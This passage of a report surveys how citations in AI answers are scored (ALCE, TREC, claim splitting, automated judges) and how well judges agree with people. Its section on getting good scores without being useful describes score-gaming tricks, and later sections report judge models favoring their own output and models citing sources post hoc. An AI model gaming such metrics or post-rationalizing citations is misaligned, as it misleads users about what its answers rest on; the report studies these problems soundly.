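| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

The study's best-known results are its averages, 51.5% recall and 74.5% precision. YouChat's recall is so low that the average isn't representative of any of the four products, and the other three average 65%.

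Precision was highest for the engine whose answers people found least useful. Liu, Zhang and Liang think that copying explains this. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased web pages about biological evolution. The pages supported its answer, but the answer had little to do with the question. This example is better evidence than the correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness, which comes from only four products.

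### How ALCE computes the two scores

An annotator needed about four minutes to check each answer with citations. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotator with software. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions in three sets, which systems answer using 100-word passages. To judge support, an entailment model reads a text and a statement s and outputs φ(text, s), which is 1 if the text implies s and 0 if it doesn't.

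Let s be a statement and C the set of passages it cites. The statement's recall is 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise. The answer's citation recall is the average recall of its statements.

Precision takes one more step. A citation c is "irrelevant" if both of these conditions hold:

- φ(c, s) = 0, so the passage does not support the statement alone;
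- φ(C without c, s) = 1, so the other passages support the statement without it.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's citation precision is the average of its citations' scores. Without the recall requirement, a lone citation to a useless passage would score 1, because removing it leaves nothing that supports the statement and so it never meets the second condition for irrelevance.

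Take an answer with three statements:

| Statement | What it cites | Recall | Score of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | A, which is enough alone, and B, which adds nothing | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| S2 | C, which does not support it | 0 | C: 0 |
| S3 | Nothing | 0 | None |

Recall is 1/3 because one of the three statements has support. Precision is also 1/3 because only one of the three citations contributes support. Different repairs improve the two scores. If the system deletes B and C, precision rises to 1 and recall stays at 1/3. If it deletes S3 instead, recall rises to 1/2 and precision stays at 1/3.

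Gao and colleagues tested a ChatGPT model in 2023. On factual questions from Wikipedia, its citations scored 73.6% for recall and 72.5% for precision. On open-ended questions from Reddit, they scored 51.1% and 50.0%. When the model answered the factual questions from memory and software then looked for a matching passage, both scores fell to 26.7%.

Researchers still use the benchmark. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to connect each citation marker with the content of its document and reported the gain in ALCE scores. Many papers now combine recall and precision into F1, their harmonic mean, which can hide a real difference between models. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B cited sources for its own answers with 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision. A much smaller model, adapted for the task, added citations to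 the same answers with 54.8% recall and 65.9% precision. Their F1 scores were 59.7 and 59.8, although the small model left more statements without full support and gave fewer unnecessary citations.

### One sentence, five scores

ALCE's precision rule is flawed when a statement needs more than one source. Suppose a system answers the coup question from earlier in this report with: "Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo [K][N], and a coup took place there on 28 March 2004 [M]." Documents K and N both identify the capital, and M reports the coup in Kinshasa.

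The three passages together support the sentence, so recall is 1. K is irrelevant because it doesn't support the whole sentence alone, and M and N support it without K. N is irrelevant for the same reason, since K and M are enough without it. Only M counts as relevant, so precision is 1/3. But a reader still needs either K or N along with M, and precision would have been 1 if the system had cited only one of those two.

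Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule wrongly penalizes some citations that support part of a statement. They kept it because no model at the time could recognize partial support reliably. Other scoring rules treat the same sentence quite differently:

| Scoring rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 1 | 1/3 |
| The 2023 human audit | 1 | 1 |
| Separate score for each claim | 1 | 1 |
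| Partial credit, first citation only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each source must support the whole sentence alone | Not scored | 0 |

The choice of rule can also change which model scores higher. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs with ALCE's precision and with a redefined version. Under ALCE's rule, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 39.5% and the much smaller Llama 2 7B scored 61.6%. Under the redefined version, GPT-3.5 Turbo was slightly ahead, with 72.3% to Llama 2 7B's 70.3%.

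### Splitting sentences into claims

Scoring by sentence is crude because a sentence with four claims fails if one of them lacks support. *ALiiCE* (2024) divides each sentence into its smallest claims and computes recall and precision for each. Its case study includes a sentence that makes two claims and cites two passages. The first passage supports both claims, and the second passage supports only one. ALCE's rule counts the second passage as irrelevant because the first is enough for the whole sentence, whereas scoring by claim credits the second passage for the claim it supports. Splitting also gives the entailment model less text to read at once, which reduces errors on long passages.

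However, there is no agreed definition of a claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang therefore used sentences as the unit, although they knew that many sentences make several claims. The more finely a statement is split, the less one unsupported detail among supported ones lowers the score. Splitting can also lose the connection between claims. For "The landlord raised the rent because the tenant complained", a source could confirm the rent increase and the complaint without showing that one caused the other. A careful splitter would keep the causal claim as a third item, but the score would then depend on how well the splitting was done.

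### Partial support

Partial credit avoids the splitting problem by grading the sentence as a whole. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems that has included RAG since 2024. TREC assessors grade the support for each sentence as full, partial or none, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. Weighted precision is the total score divided by the number of judged citations, and weighted recall is the total score divided by the number of sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three sentences: one has partial support, one has full support and one cites nothing. Precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

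Scores depend heavily on how partial support is counted. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) report 6,742 judgments that NIST's assessors made from scratch on answers from 45 systems. The assessors found full support in 41%, partial support in 25% and none in 35%. The same judgments can fairly be scored as 41% if partial support counts as failure, 53% if it gets half credit, or 65% if it counts as success.

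A grade of 0.5 also doesn't show what is missing from the source, which could be a harmless detail or a word such as "not" that reverses the meaning. Partial support is also the hardest grade for software to identify. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (2024) found that even the best automatic measures had difficulty identifying it.

To save money, TREC's assessors read only the first passage each sentence cites, although in 2024 a system could cite up to 20. A sentence that needs two sources can therefore get at most half credit. A system also loses nothing by adding 19 useless citations after a good one, even though precision is supposed to discourage this.

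### Spans and gold documents

When a system cites a whole document, the reader still has to find the relevant passage. Some systems therefore cite a span, meaning a particular sentence or short excerpt. *LongCite* (2024) compares citing 128-token blocks of the source with citing numbered sentences. Cutting the source into blocks is simple but often breaks sentences in half, while numbering the sentences lets the reader check complete ones.

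In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had models name a document and copy out the supporting words after every claim, then scored both against the documents and excerpts that annotators had marked as correct. On biomedical questions, the small model Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 58.1 for documents but only 6.2 for excerpts.

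That gap probably overstates how bad the model is at finding evidence. The excerpt score measures overlap of words and characters, so a different sentence that states the same fact gets little credit. Imperfect copying also lowers the score. When software replaced each near-quotation with the closest matching text in the document, the score rose to 24.2. On another set of questions, it rose from 12.8 to 61.9.

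Gold documents make scoring easy, because software can compare two lists without judging support. But a good source that the annotators didn't list counts as an error. The method can also miss misattributions. One version, which the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) calls citation overlap, compares all the citations in an answer with the gold list for that question. If an answer cites exactly the gold documents but swaps the citations of two sentences, both citations are wrong but the overlap is still perfect.

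Yeginbergen and colleagues' results on ASQA, a set of factual questions, support the same conclusion. A system that wrote its answer first and looked for evidence afterwards had the highest document score, 93.7, but the lowest similarity in meaning between its claims and the excerpts it cited. Finding the right document was easy because each question came with an average of 1.6 documents.

### How to get a good score without being useful

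The simplest way to inflate citation scores is to copy a source. Gao and colleagues submitted the top search result as the answer, with a citation to itself, and it scored 99.4% on both recall and precision. Its first two sentences alone scored 98.7%, but they contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE can detect this copying because it also measures correctness and fluency, whereas a study that reports only citation scores would miss it.

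Obvious statements also raise the scores. If the answer with S1, S2 and S3 gained three trivial sentences, each with one good citation, recall and precision would both double to 4/6, even though all the original faults would remain. Something similar happens in real answers. One question in the 2025 TREC evaluation, which software had written from a group of related queries, was about the societal impact of sports, "particularly concerning athlete compensation, inclusion, cultural influence, and the business side". An example answer included a sentence saying that the impact of sports encompasses those four things. It was assessed as fully supported, so it counted as much as an informative sentence would.

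A system can also raise its precision by citing only when it is sure, since uncited statements lower only recall. Precision therefore means little without recall. High recall is easier to achieve with longer sources, because they are more likely to contain the necessary sentence somewhere. ALCE's passages have 100 words, while commercial systems usually cite whole web pages. A system that cited an entire legal code for every statement about the law might score very well, but a reader could hardly check any of it. *L-CiteEval* (2024) varies passage length by task, using long passages for questions about a single document and short ones for summaries, which makes scores on its different tasks hard to compare.

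Optimizing for the automatic score inflates it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. In a sample that people also graded, automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, while recall by the human grades rose about half as much, from 74.7% to 79.3%.

Even a genuine perfect score does not show that the claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded truth and source quality from their test, and Liu, Zhang and Liang warn that a verifiable statement is not necessarily factual. In the invented Westmark answer about withholding rent, the only sentence that earns credit is the one supported by its citation to *Dunn*, the overruled case. Citation recall and precision are both 1/3.

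### How current systems score

Since 2025, most tests have moved from short answers to the long reports that research agents write from web searches. The published results are far apart:

| Study | What it measured | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (2025) | Citations whose page supports the claim | OpenAI Deep Research to Claude with search | 78% to 94% |
| *DeepTRACE* (2025) | Citations whose source supports the statement | Commercial search engines and research agents | 40% to 80% |
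| *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) | Pairs of a statement and a page in which the page supports the facts | 11 commercial models | 39% to 77% |
| *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) | Statements that their sources support | Three open-source research agents | 7% to 59% |

Rao and colleagues, who quote the DeepResearch Bench figures, think that support scores of this kind are too high because they are calculated on the assumption that the cited addresses exist. How much this matters depends on how a study treats dead links. Suppose that 10 of 100 citations are fabricated and that 81 of the other 90 support their statements. The support score is 90% if the study drops the fabricated citations and 81% if it counts them as failures.

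*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One records which sources a statement cites, and the other records which sources actually support it. Comparing them separates statements with the wrong citation from statements that none of the listed sources supports. No listed source supported 74.6% of the statements from YouChat's deep research mode and 97.5% of those from Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with the study's 40% citation accuracy for the same mode, which would require a large share of the citations to be attached to the 2.5% of statements that had any support.

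*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of recent models. The researchers gave 14 models the same search tools and asked for cited reports. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the statements much less often. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on support at 76.8%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 68.9% and GPT-5.2 at 58.8%. GPT-5 Mini scored 38.9%. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 (54.2%) scored below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 (47.7%) scored below GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 (58.7%) scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5 (51.8%). The developers have since replaced these models too.

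The scoring is strict. The judge compares each statement with one page at a time and gives no partial credit, so the sentence about Kinshasa would fail three times. When several sentences come before a marker, the software also assigns the marker to all of them, including sentences the model may not have meant to cite. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 queries, but the share of queries for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of 1/30, which suggests about 30 queries per model. If so, differences of a few points between models mean little.

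Onweller and colleagues' most striking result is that support fell when models could search more. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered support from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the sources stayed on topic. They conclude that models lose track of facts when they have too many sources. That may be right, but more searching probably also produces longer reports, and the experiment did not hold length constant. *CiteEval* (2025) found that longer answers leave a larger share of sentences uncited (a correlation of 0.68). The software would assign uncited sentences to the next citation marker and often mark them as failures, so some of the decline could come from the scoring.

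Hirsch and colleagues measured recall for three open-source agents near the top of a public ranking. Nvidia's AI-Q scored 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. On a larger set of 50 queries, AI-Q had a recall of 64.5% and a precision of 87.6%, so most of its citations were good, but too many statements lacked adequate ones. Telling the report-writing agent not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6%. Giving it excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes raised recall to 69.7%. With standard errors of three to four points, neither gain is certain, but both changes are easy to make and precision also rose.

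Their analysis also shows that citation recall is a poor guide to the kind of failure. In AI-Q's reports, about 31% of the errors were invented content. In the rest, the content matched what the agent had read, but the citation was missing, incomplete or based on uncited notes. Only about 11% of MS-Agent's errors were invented content, and it sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of a source. For TrajectoryKit the figure was 95%, and the invented content was often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. If each failed statement has one error, AI-Q invented something in roughly 13% of its statements, MS-Agent in 8% and TrajectoryKit in 88%. By that estimate, MS-Agent invented less than AI-Q, even though its citation recall was half as high.

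## How far automated support judges agree with people

Most of the scores for current systems in the previous section come from support judges, models that decide whether a source supports a claim. Researchers test these judges by having people grade the same citations. The better judges rank systems much as people do but often disagree with people about individual citations.

### Two kinds of judge

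An entailment classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to judge whether one text implies another. It takes a source text and a claim, without instructions, and returns a score between 0 and 1 that users treat as the probability that the source supports the claim. AutoAIS, a classifier common in citation research, originally output only 1 or 0. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, a 2024 comparison of such tools, used the probability that AutoAIS assigned to "1" as the classifier's score.

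Most of the classifiers in that comparison read at most 512 tokens (fewer than 400 words), so the researchers split each cited web page into chunks of up to 150 words. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) moved a window along the passage and counted support found anywhere in it. They warn that reading only the start of a passage inflates the measured rate of unsupported citations severalfold.

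The other kind of judge is a general language model with written instructions. For the 2024 TREC evaluation, Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o one statement and one passage, suggested the "according to" test, and asked it to grade the support as full, partial or none, without an explanation. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues gave eight judges the content of the cited page and asked for a 1 or a 0 with a reason. Such models can read much longer texts than the classifiers, but they can still overlook part of a text. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence and graded the sentence as fully supported.

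### Where the threshold enters

Someone must choose a threshold to turn a classifier's score into a verdict. A citation that scores 0.6 passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.7. A prompted judge that answers yes or no has no visible threshold, but the wording of its instructions similarly affects how strict it is. Leung and colleagues ask their judge whether the facts and numbers are "present in" the page. A judge that applies this wording literally could reject the earlier claim about George Harrison's age, because the page gives only the dates needed to calculate it.

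Goo and colleagues measured how much strictness varies. They ran five judges on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with human labels:

| Judge | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check attribution | 90% | 54% |
| The judge from the OpenScholar system | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
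| RAGAS, a prompt-based evaluation tool | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment classifier | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore and DeBERTa are about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Given one random claim of each kind, AttrScore gives the supported one a higher score 88% of the time, DeBERTa 90% and GPT-4o 87%. (This measure is called AUC, and 50% is chance.) With 208 pairs, these differences are too small to be meaningful. Most of the contrast in the table comes from the judges' different thresholds for counting a claim as supported.

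The same judges then checked answers written by AI research systems. The measured rate of unsupported citations was three to six times as high with the strictest judge as with the most lenient, and measured rates ranged overall from about 3% to about 18%. Goo and colleagues attribute much of the increase to strict judges rejecting good citations. That is plausible, but the true rate is unknown because people had not labelled these answers.

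The SciFact error rates can't be used to correct these figures. If DeBERTa had rejected 75% of the good citations, as it did on SciFact, it would have flagged far more than 18% of the total. The new citations were evidently easier to recognize as supported, probably because a generated sentence often paraphrases the passage it cites.

Three of the judges also flagged different citations. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, when one judge flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. Some of this disagreement arises simply because some judges are stricter than others. For example, a judge that flags 4% of citations can match at most a quarter of the flags from a judge that flags 16%.

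One solution is to set the threshold with human labels. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations and the user wants to catch 90% of such citations. The user sorts the 99 by the judge's score, takes the 90th lowest score as the threshold, and flags every citation that scores at or below it. If new unsupported citations resemble those 99, each has at least a 90% chance of being flagged.

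Goo and colleagues set a threshold using unrelated passages from the same research paper as examples of unsupported citations. The threshold caught 90% of similar cases, but only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims, where the passage is on the right topic, as it usually is in real misattributions.

### The 2024 comparison of metrics

*Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* compared nine metrics with the labels that annotators had given to 12,681 pairs of statements and citations in the 2023 audit of search engines. The annotators had found full support in 6,616 pairs, partial support in 1,445 and none in 4,620. Five of the metrics were entailment classifiers, two measured similarity between texts, and two were prompts for GPT-3.5.

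The first of three tests measured the correlation between metric scores and human grades. The second used AUC to check how well a metric separated each pair of grades. The third mixed the cited text with irrelevant chunks and checked whether the metric ranked supporting text first.

| Metric | Full or no support | Full or partial | Partial or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS (entailment) | 92.6% | 82.3% | 73.9% |
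| AlignScore (entailment) | 90.8% | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| BERTScore (similarity) | 91.6% | 75.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT-3.5, three-level grade | 57.8% | 52.8% | 55.5% |

AutoAIS correlated most strongly with people's judgments (0.64) and was the best at recognizing full support. BERTScore was better at distinguishing partial support from none, and it came first in the ranking test.

A classifier trained to decide whether a text implies a whole statement may score a half-supported statement close to zero. A similarity metric scores higher when half of the content matches, so it distinguishes partial support from no support fairly well. But it also gives a high score to a passage that covers the same subject without confirming the claim. The researchers think irrelevant text causes more ranking errors for entailment classifiers than for similarity metrics.

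GPT-3.5 performed close to chance, but this result is the most outdated. By 2025, larger prompted models had matched or outperformed classifiers.

### Later tests against human grades

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of judge on four sets of summaries that people had checked for invented content. Most of the team came from Vectara, a company that publishes a ranking of models by how often they invent content. Summaries carry no citations, but judging them is almost the same task as judging citations, because the judge compares a text with its source.

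Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on good summaries and the accuracy on bad ones, so a program that never flags anything scores 50%. By this measure, GPT-4o averaged 77.4% with its best prompt. A classifier with 7 billion parameters reached 73.5%, and Vectara's classifier, with 110 million parameters, reached 65.8%. Splitting summaries into claims first helped some classifiers and hurt others.

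No judge exceeded 69% on FaithBench, the hardest of the four sets. FaithBench selected articles on which automatic detectors disagreed, so that figure understates how well the judges would do on ordinary text.

Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, raised the best FaithBench result to 84.0% by showing the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, nine other summaries of the same article that people had annotated. The judge flagged 322 of 396 bad summaries and passed 176 of 203 good ones. The method works for a benchmark that reuses its articles, but not for a tool that answers new questions, because there are no annotated answers to show the judge.

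The 84.0% also excludes 151 difficult summaries that people had labelled "benign" (the added information was true but absent from the article) or "questionable". FaithJudge called 79 of these consistent and 72 inconsistent.

The TREC study used real citations and is the largest of these tests. In its main condition, NIST's assessors graded 6,742 pairs without seeing GPT-4o's grades. The two sets of grades matched exactly on 56% of pairs, and the published totals imply a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient. It found no support in 18% of pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors. With half credit for partial support, the same answers would score 64% using GPT-4o's grades and 53% using the assessors' grades.

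Agreement rose to 72% (kappa about 0.57) on another 4,165 pairs, for which assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own. These pairs came from different questions, but the most likely explanation for the rise is that people tend to accept a grade they are shown. Human labels made this way are therefore a poor test of the model whose grades the assessors saw.

GPT-4o did much better at comparing systems. The rank correlation between its ranking of the 45 systems and the human ranking was at least 0.79, so the two put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Each system's score averages many verdicts, and a judge that is equally lenient with every system doesn't change their order. Upadhyay and colleagues used an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, as the automatic judge for TREC 2025, so the automatic scores from the two years aren't directly comparable.

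Percent agreement can be misleading when one grade is common. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) describes a judge for a related TREC task on news articles. The judge matched 86.7% of human labels, but its kappa was only 0.50.

Yeginbergen and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with two of the paper's authors on 50 citations, each graded for support from 1 to 5. Most disagreements, whether between the two people or between a person and the model, were between neighboring grades, especially 1 and 2. The team then merged those two grades into "no support", which removes many of the disagreements without making anyone's grading more accurate. The sample is also small, so a judge that matched 40 of the 50 human grades could have a true agreement rate anywhere from 67% to 89%.

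### Same overall score, opposite errors

Leung and colleagues tested eight newer judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the scoring method from *Cited but Not Verified*. They used a long report on 25 topics and deliberately corrupted about 60% of its claims, for instance by calling the Taylor series a finite sum when the source says it is infinite. Six language models produced the reference labels, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled disagreements between the models. Only 18.4% of the 624 citations supported their claims. That is surprisingly low given that about 40% of the claims were unedited, so either many of the original citations were poor or the labels are strict.

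On support, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the differences in F1 were within the margin of error. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest, with no clear gain in accuracy. But judges with nearly the same overall score made very different mistakes, as the counts implied by the published rates make clear:

| | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
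| Good citations rejected (of 115) | 54 | 21 |
| Bad citations accepted (of 509) | 12 | 71 |
| F1 for supported citations | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Support rate the judge would report (true rate 18%) | 12% | 26% |

Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main problem is rejecting good citations. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted more than three times as many bad citations as it rejected good ones.

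The researchers' ranking of the judges is also doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 on support, 0.75, but it was also one of the six models that produced the labels. On the disputed cases that the human reviewer settled, its F1 fell to 0.67, and GPT-5.4-mini, which had no part in the labelling, came first with 0.78. The researchers don't think this overlap between judges and labellers affects their main findings, and it probably doesn't affect the finding about cost.

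### Typical errors

Both kinds of judge have difficulty with partial support. One statement in the 2024 comparison contrasted love, which "leads to growth", with being in love, which "is about ownership". The source covered only the first half. People graded it as partial support, but AutoAIS gave it a score of 0.0004. GPT-4o tends to err in the other direction. It often chose "partial" for TREC passages that shared a theme with the sentence but supported none of it.

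Splitting a page into chunks can remove context. In one example, the statement was that some people believe athletes should be allowed performance-enhancing drugs. The cited chunk contained an argument that children who train as professionals should be allowed "the same drugs", but it didn't specify which drugs. The annotators graded this as full support, but AutoAIS gave it a score of 0.055.

Similar wording can mislead an automated judge even when the context is complete. In one case, a statement listed wrist splints, anti-inflammatory drugs and surgery as treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome, but the source said only that early treatment can often relieve the symptoms without surgery. AutoAIS gave the statement a score of 0.52, although people found no support for it in the source.

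The newer judges catch most altered facts. In Leung and colleagues' test, they rejected about 86% of claims with the subtlest changes, such as understated numbers or a finding credited to the wrong person, and nearly all claims reversed by adding "not". But a judge that only looks for a matching number could miss support that requires calculation. For example, one TREC answer described a singer's former partner as nine years older, and a passage it cited gave their ages as 29 and 20.

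Some claims need facts from more than one place. Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o one passage at a time because that seemed to work better, but no single passage can fully support the earlier example about a coup in Kinshasa. The same problem can occur within one document. If Harrison's birth date is in the first chunk and the album's release date is in the fifth, a classifier that scores each chunk separately never processes both dates together.

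Court opinions combine several of these difficulties because they report the losing side's arguments at length. In the invented Westmark example, *Ortega* allowed a tenant to pay withheld rent into a court account but did not require it. The opinion might well say, "The landlord argues that the tenant must pay the withheld rent into a court account," and then reject the argument two pages later. That sentence contains nearly every word of the false claim, and only "the landlord argues" shows that it isn't the court's view. If the argument runs over several paragraphs, a chunk from the middle may not include even that phrase. Westlaw's tool made a similar mistake when it presented a defendant's announcement about Second Life as something the court had recognized.

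Goo and colleagues' results suggest that classifiers will have difficulty with passages that contradict a claim but share its vocabulary. On SciFact, contradicting passages shared about as much vocabulary with the claim as supporting passages did. AttrScore gave the supporting passages an average score of 0.83 and the contradicting ones 0.50, but many contradicting passages still scored above a lenient threshold.

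### Agreement among people sets a limit

Human graders make mistakes as well, and this limits what any comparison with them can show. Suppose each citation has a right answer of yes or no, a person gets it right with probability h and a judge with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

If people are right 90% of the time and errors are independent, two people agree on 82% of citations. A perfect automated judge would agree with a person on only 90%, and a judge that is right 95% of the time would agree on 86%. Treating the remaining 14% as the judge's error rate would therefore overstate its actual error rate of 5%. Agreement can also overstate a judge's accuracy, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as people will agree with them more often than a perfect judge would.

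A judge's score means little unless we also know how well two people agree on the same material. Hirsch and colleagues measured both, and their software's score was fairly close to the agreement between people. The TREC study has no figure for agreement between people on a random sample of its citations, so it is unclear how far 56% is below what a second assessor would have achieved.

Thakur and colleagues had another person regrade 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed. The new grader agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs that the assessors had graded without help, and with the assessors on 31%. Some of the assessors' mistakes were clear: one found no support for a statement that two people were both 19, although the passage gave both ages, and another apparently relied on knowledge of the topic that wasn't in the passage. Assuming that the new grader was always right,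 and that GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4o was right on about 78% of all pairs and the assessors on about 70%.

That is the best evidence for automated judges, but it depends on one person, whose grades are open to question. In one case, the statement said that "some partners" had taken advantage of the singer's naivety, but the passage named only one. The study counts GPT-4o's grade of "partial support" as a mistake, though that grade seems reasonable. Rechecking only the disagreements also misses every citation to which the person and the model gave the same wrong grade.

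### When the judge and the writer are related

Language models from the same company often share training data and methods, so they may share mistakes. If a model adds a fact from its training data that the source doesn't contain, a related judge trained on the same fact may wrongly judge the claim to be supported. The two models may misread an ambiguous passage in the same way. A judge may also score text higher when it resembles its own output.

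There is good evidence that models favor their own output when they grade whole answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. Across 13,760 judgments, models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did on average, with or without a grading rubric. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also tended to give higher scores to other models from their own family. However, the small model Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

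A judge model may give higher grades to a model from its own family because that model's answers are better, not because the judge is biased. To check for bias, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes subtracting a trusted grade from the judge's grade. To apply this to citations, suppose people accept 80% of model A's citations and 70% of model B's, and a judge from A's family accepts 85% and 75%. The judge's acceptance rate is five points above people's for both models, so it shows no favoritism. If it accepted 85% and 70%, its rate would be too high only for A, which would suggest favoritism.

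Some results suggest that judges don't always favor their own output. Tamber and colleagues had three models count invented content in summaries by several models, including two of the judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini first and itself second, and o3-mini ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first. Self-preference may well be weaker for support judges, because checking a claim against a source depends less on taste than grading an answer's overall quality does.

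Using a judge from another company is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favored models that behave like them, so the problem isn't limited to a model judging its own answers. In the TREC study, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B regraded the same 537 disputed pairs with the same prompt as OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the pairs that assessors had graded without help, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Choosing only disputed pairs lowers the second figure, but the first shows that the two companies' models often gave the same grade where a person had given a different one.

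## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

A support judge compares two texts, so it can't tell where the model got its claim. A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call such a citation correct but unfaithful. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if it meets three conditions:

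- the system retrieved the document for this answer;
- the document supports the claim;
- the document causally affected the claim.

The third condition is causal reliance, which reading the source cannot establish. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves one document stating that it is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. The citation is faithful if the answer came from that document, but post-rationalized if the model already had the answer in memory and picked a document that agreed. The user sees the same text in both cases. A model that matches words carelessly might also cite the nightlife document, but a support judge should catch that.

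### The Command-R+ experiment

Since the output looks the same either way, researchers have to change something and see what happens. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the model's documents should not change its citations if the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command-R+ with real user questions:

1. Generate an answer with citations and pick a short cited phrase, such as "Carl Weathers" in an answer about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.
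2. Append the phrase to a different document.
3. Generate the answer again with the altered document in the prompt.
4. If the phrase reappears, check whether the model now cites the altered document for it.

In one case, the altered document was a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address with "Carl Weathers" added to the end. The model cited it, along with the two documents it had cited before.

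| Document that received the phrase | Altered document cited | Phrase recovered from the altered document alone | Phrase recovered from the originally cited documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 116 of 936 (12%) | 18 of 116 (16%) | 35 of 116 (30%) |
| Relevant but uncited | 273 of 476 (57%) | 57 of 273 (21%) | 111 of 273 (41%) |
| Cited for another statement | 290 of 525 (55%) | 40 of 290 (14%) | 115 of 290 (40%) |

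Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which is more than the experiment shows. The 57% is how often the model cited one kind of altered document, counting only the cases in which the phrase reappeared. It isn't the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalized, because the researchers didn't test whether the model had relied on the documents it originally cited. Of the 702 relevant documents they altered, the model cited 273 for the phrase, or 39%.

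The rate isn't an upper or a lower bound on post-rationalization either. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations stayed in place and may have been faithful. But a model that always answered from memory and then cited the best-matching document would pass the test, because a stray phrase wouldn't change which document it cited.

An altered document may also support the claim. If a passage describes Apollo Creed as Rocky's opponent and ends with "Carl Weathers", a reader might reasonably take Weathers to be the actor. That would help explain why the model cited relevant documents so much more often than random ones.

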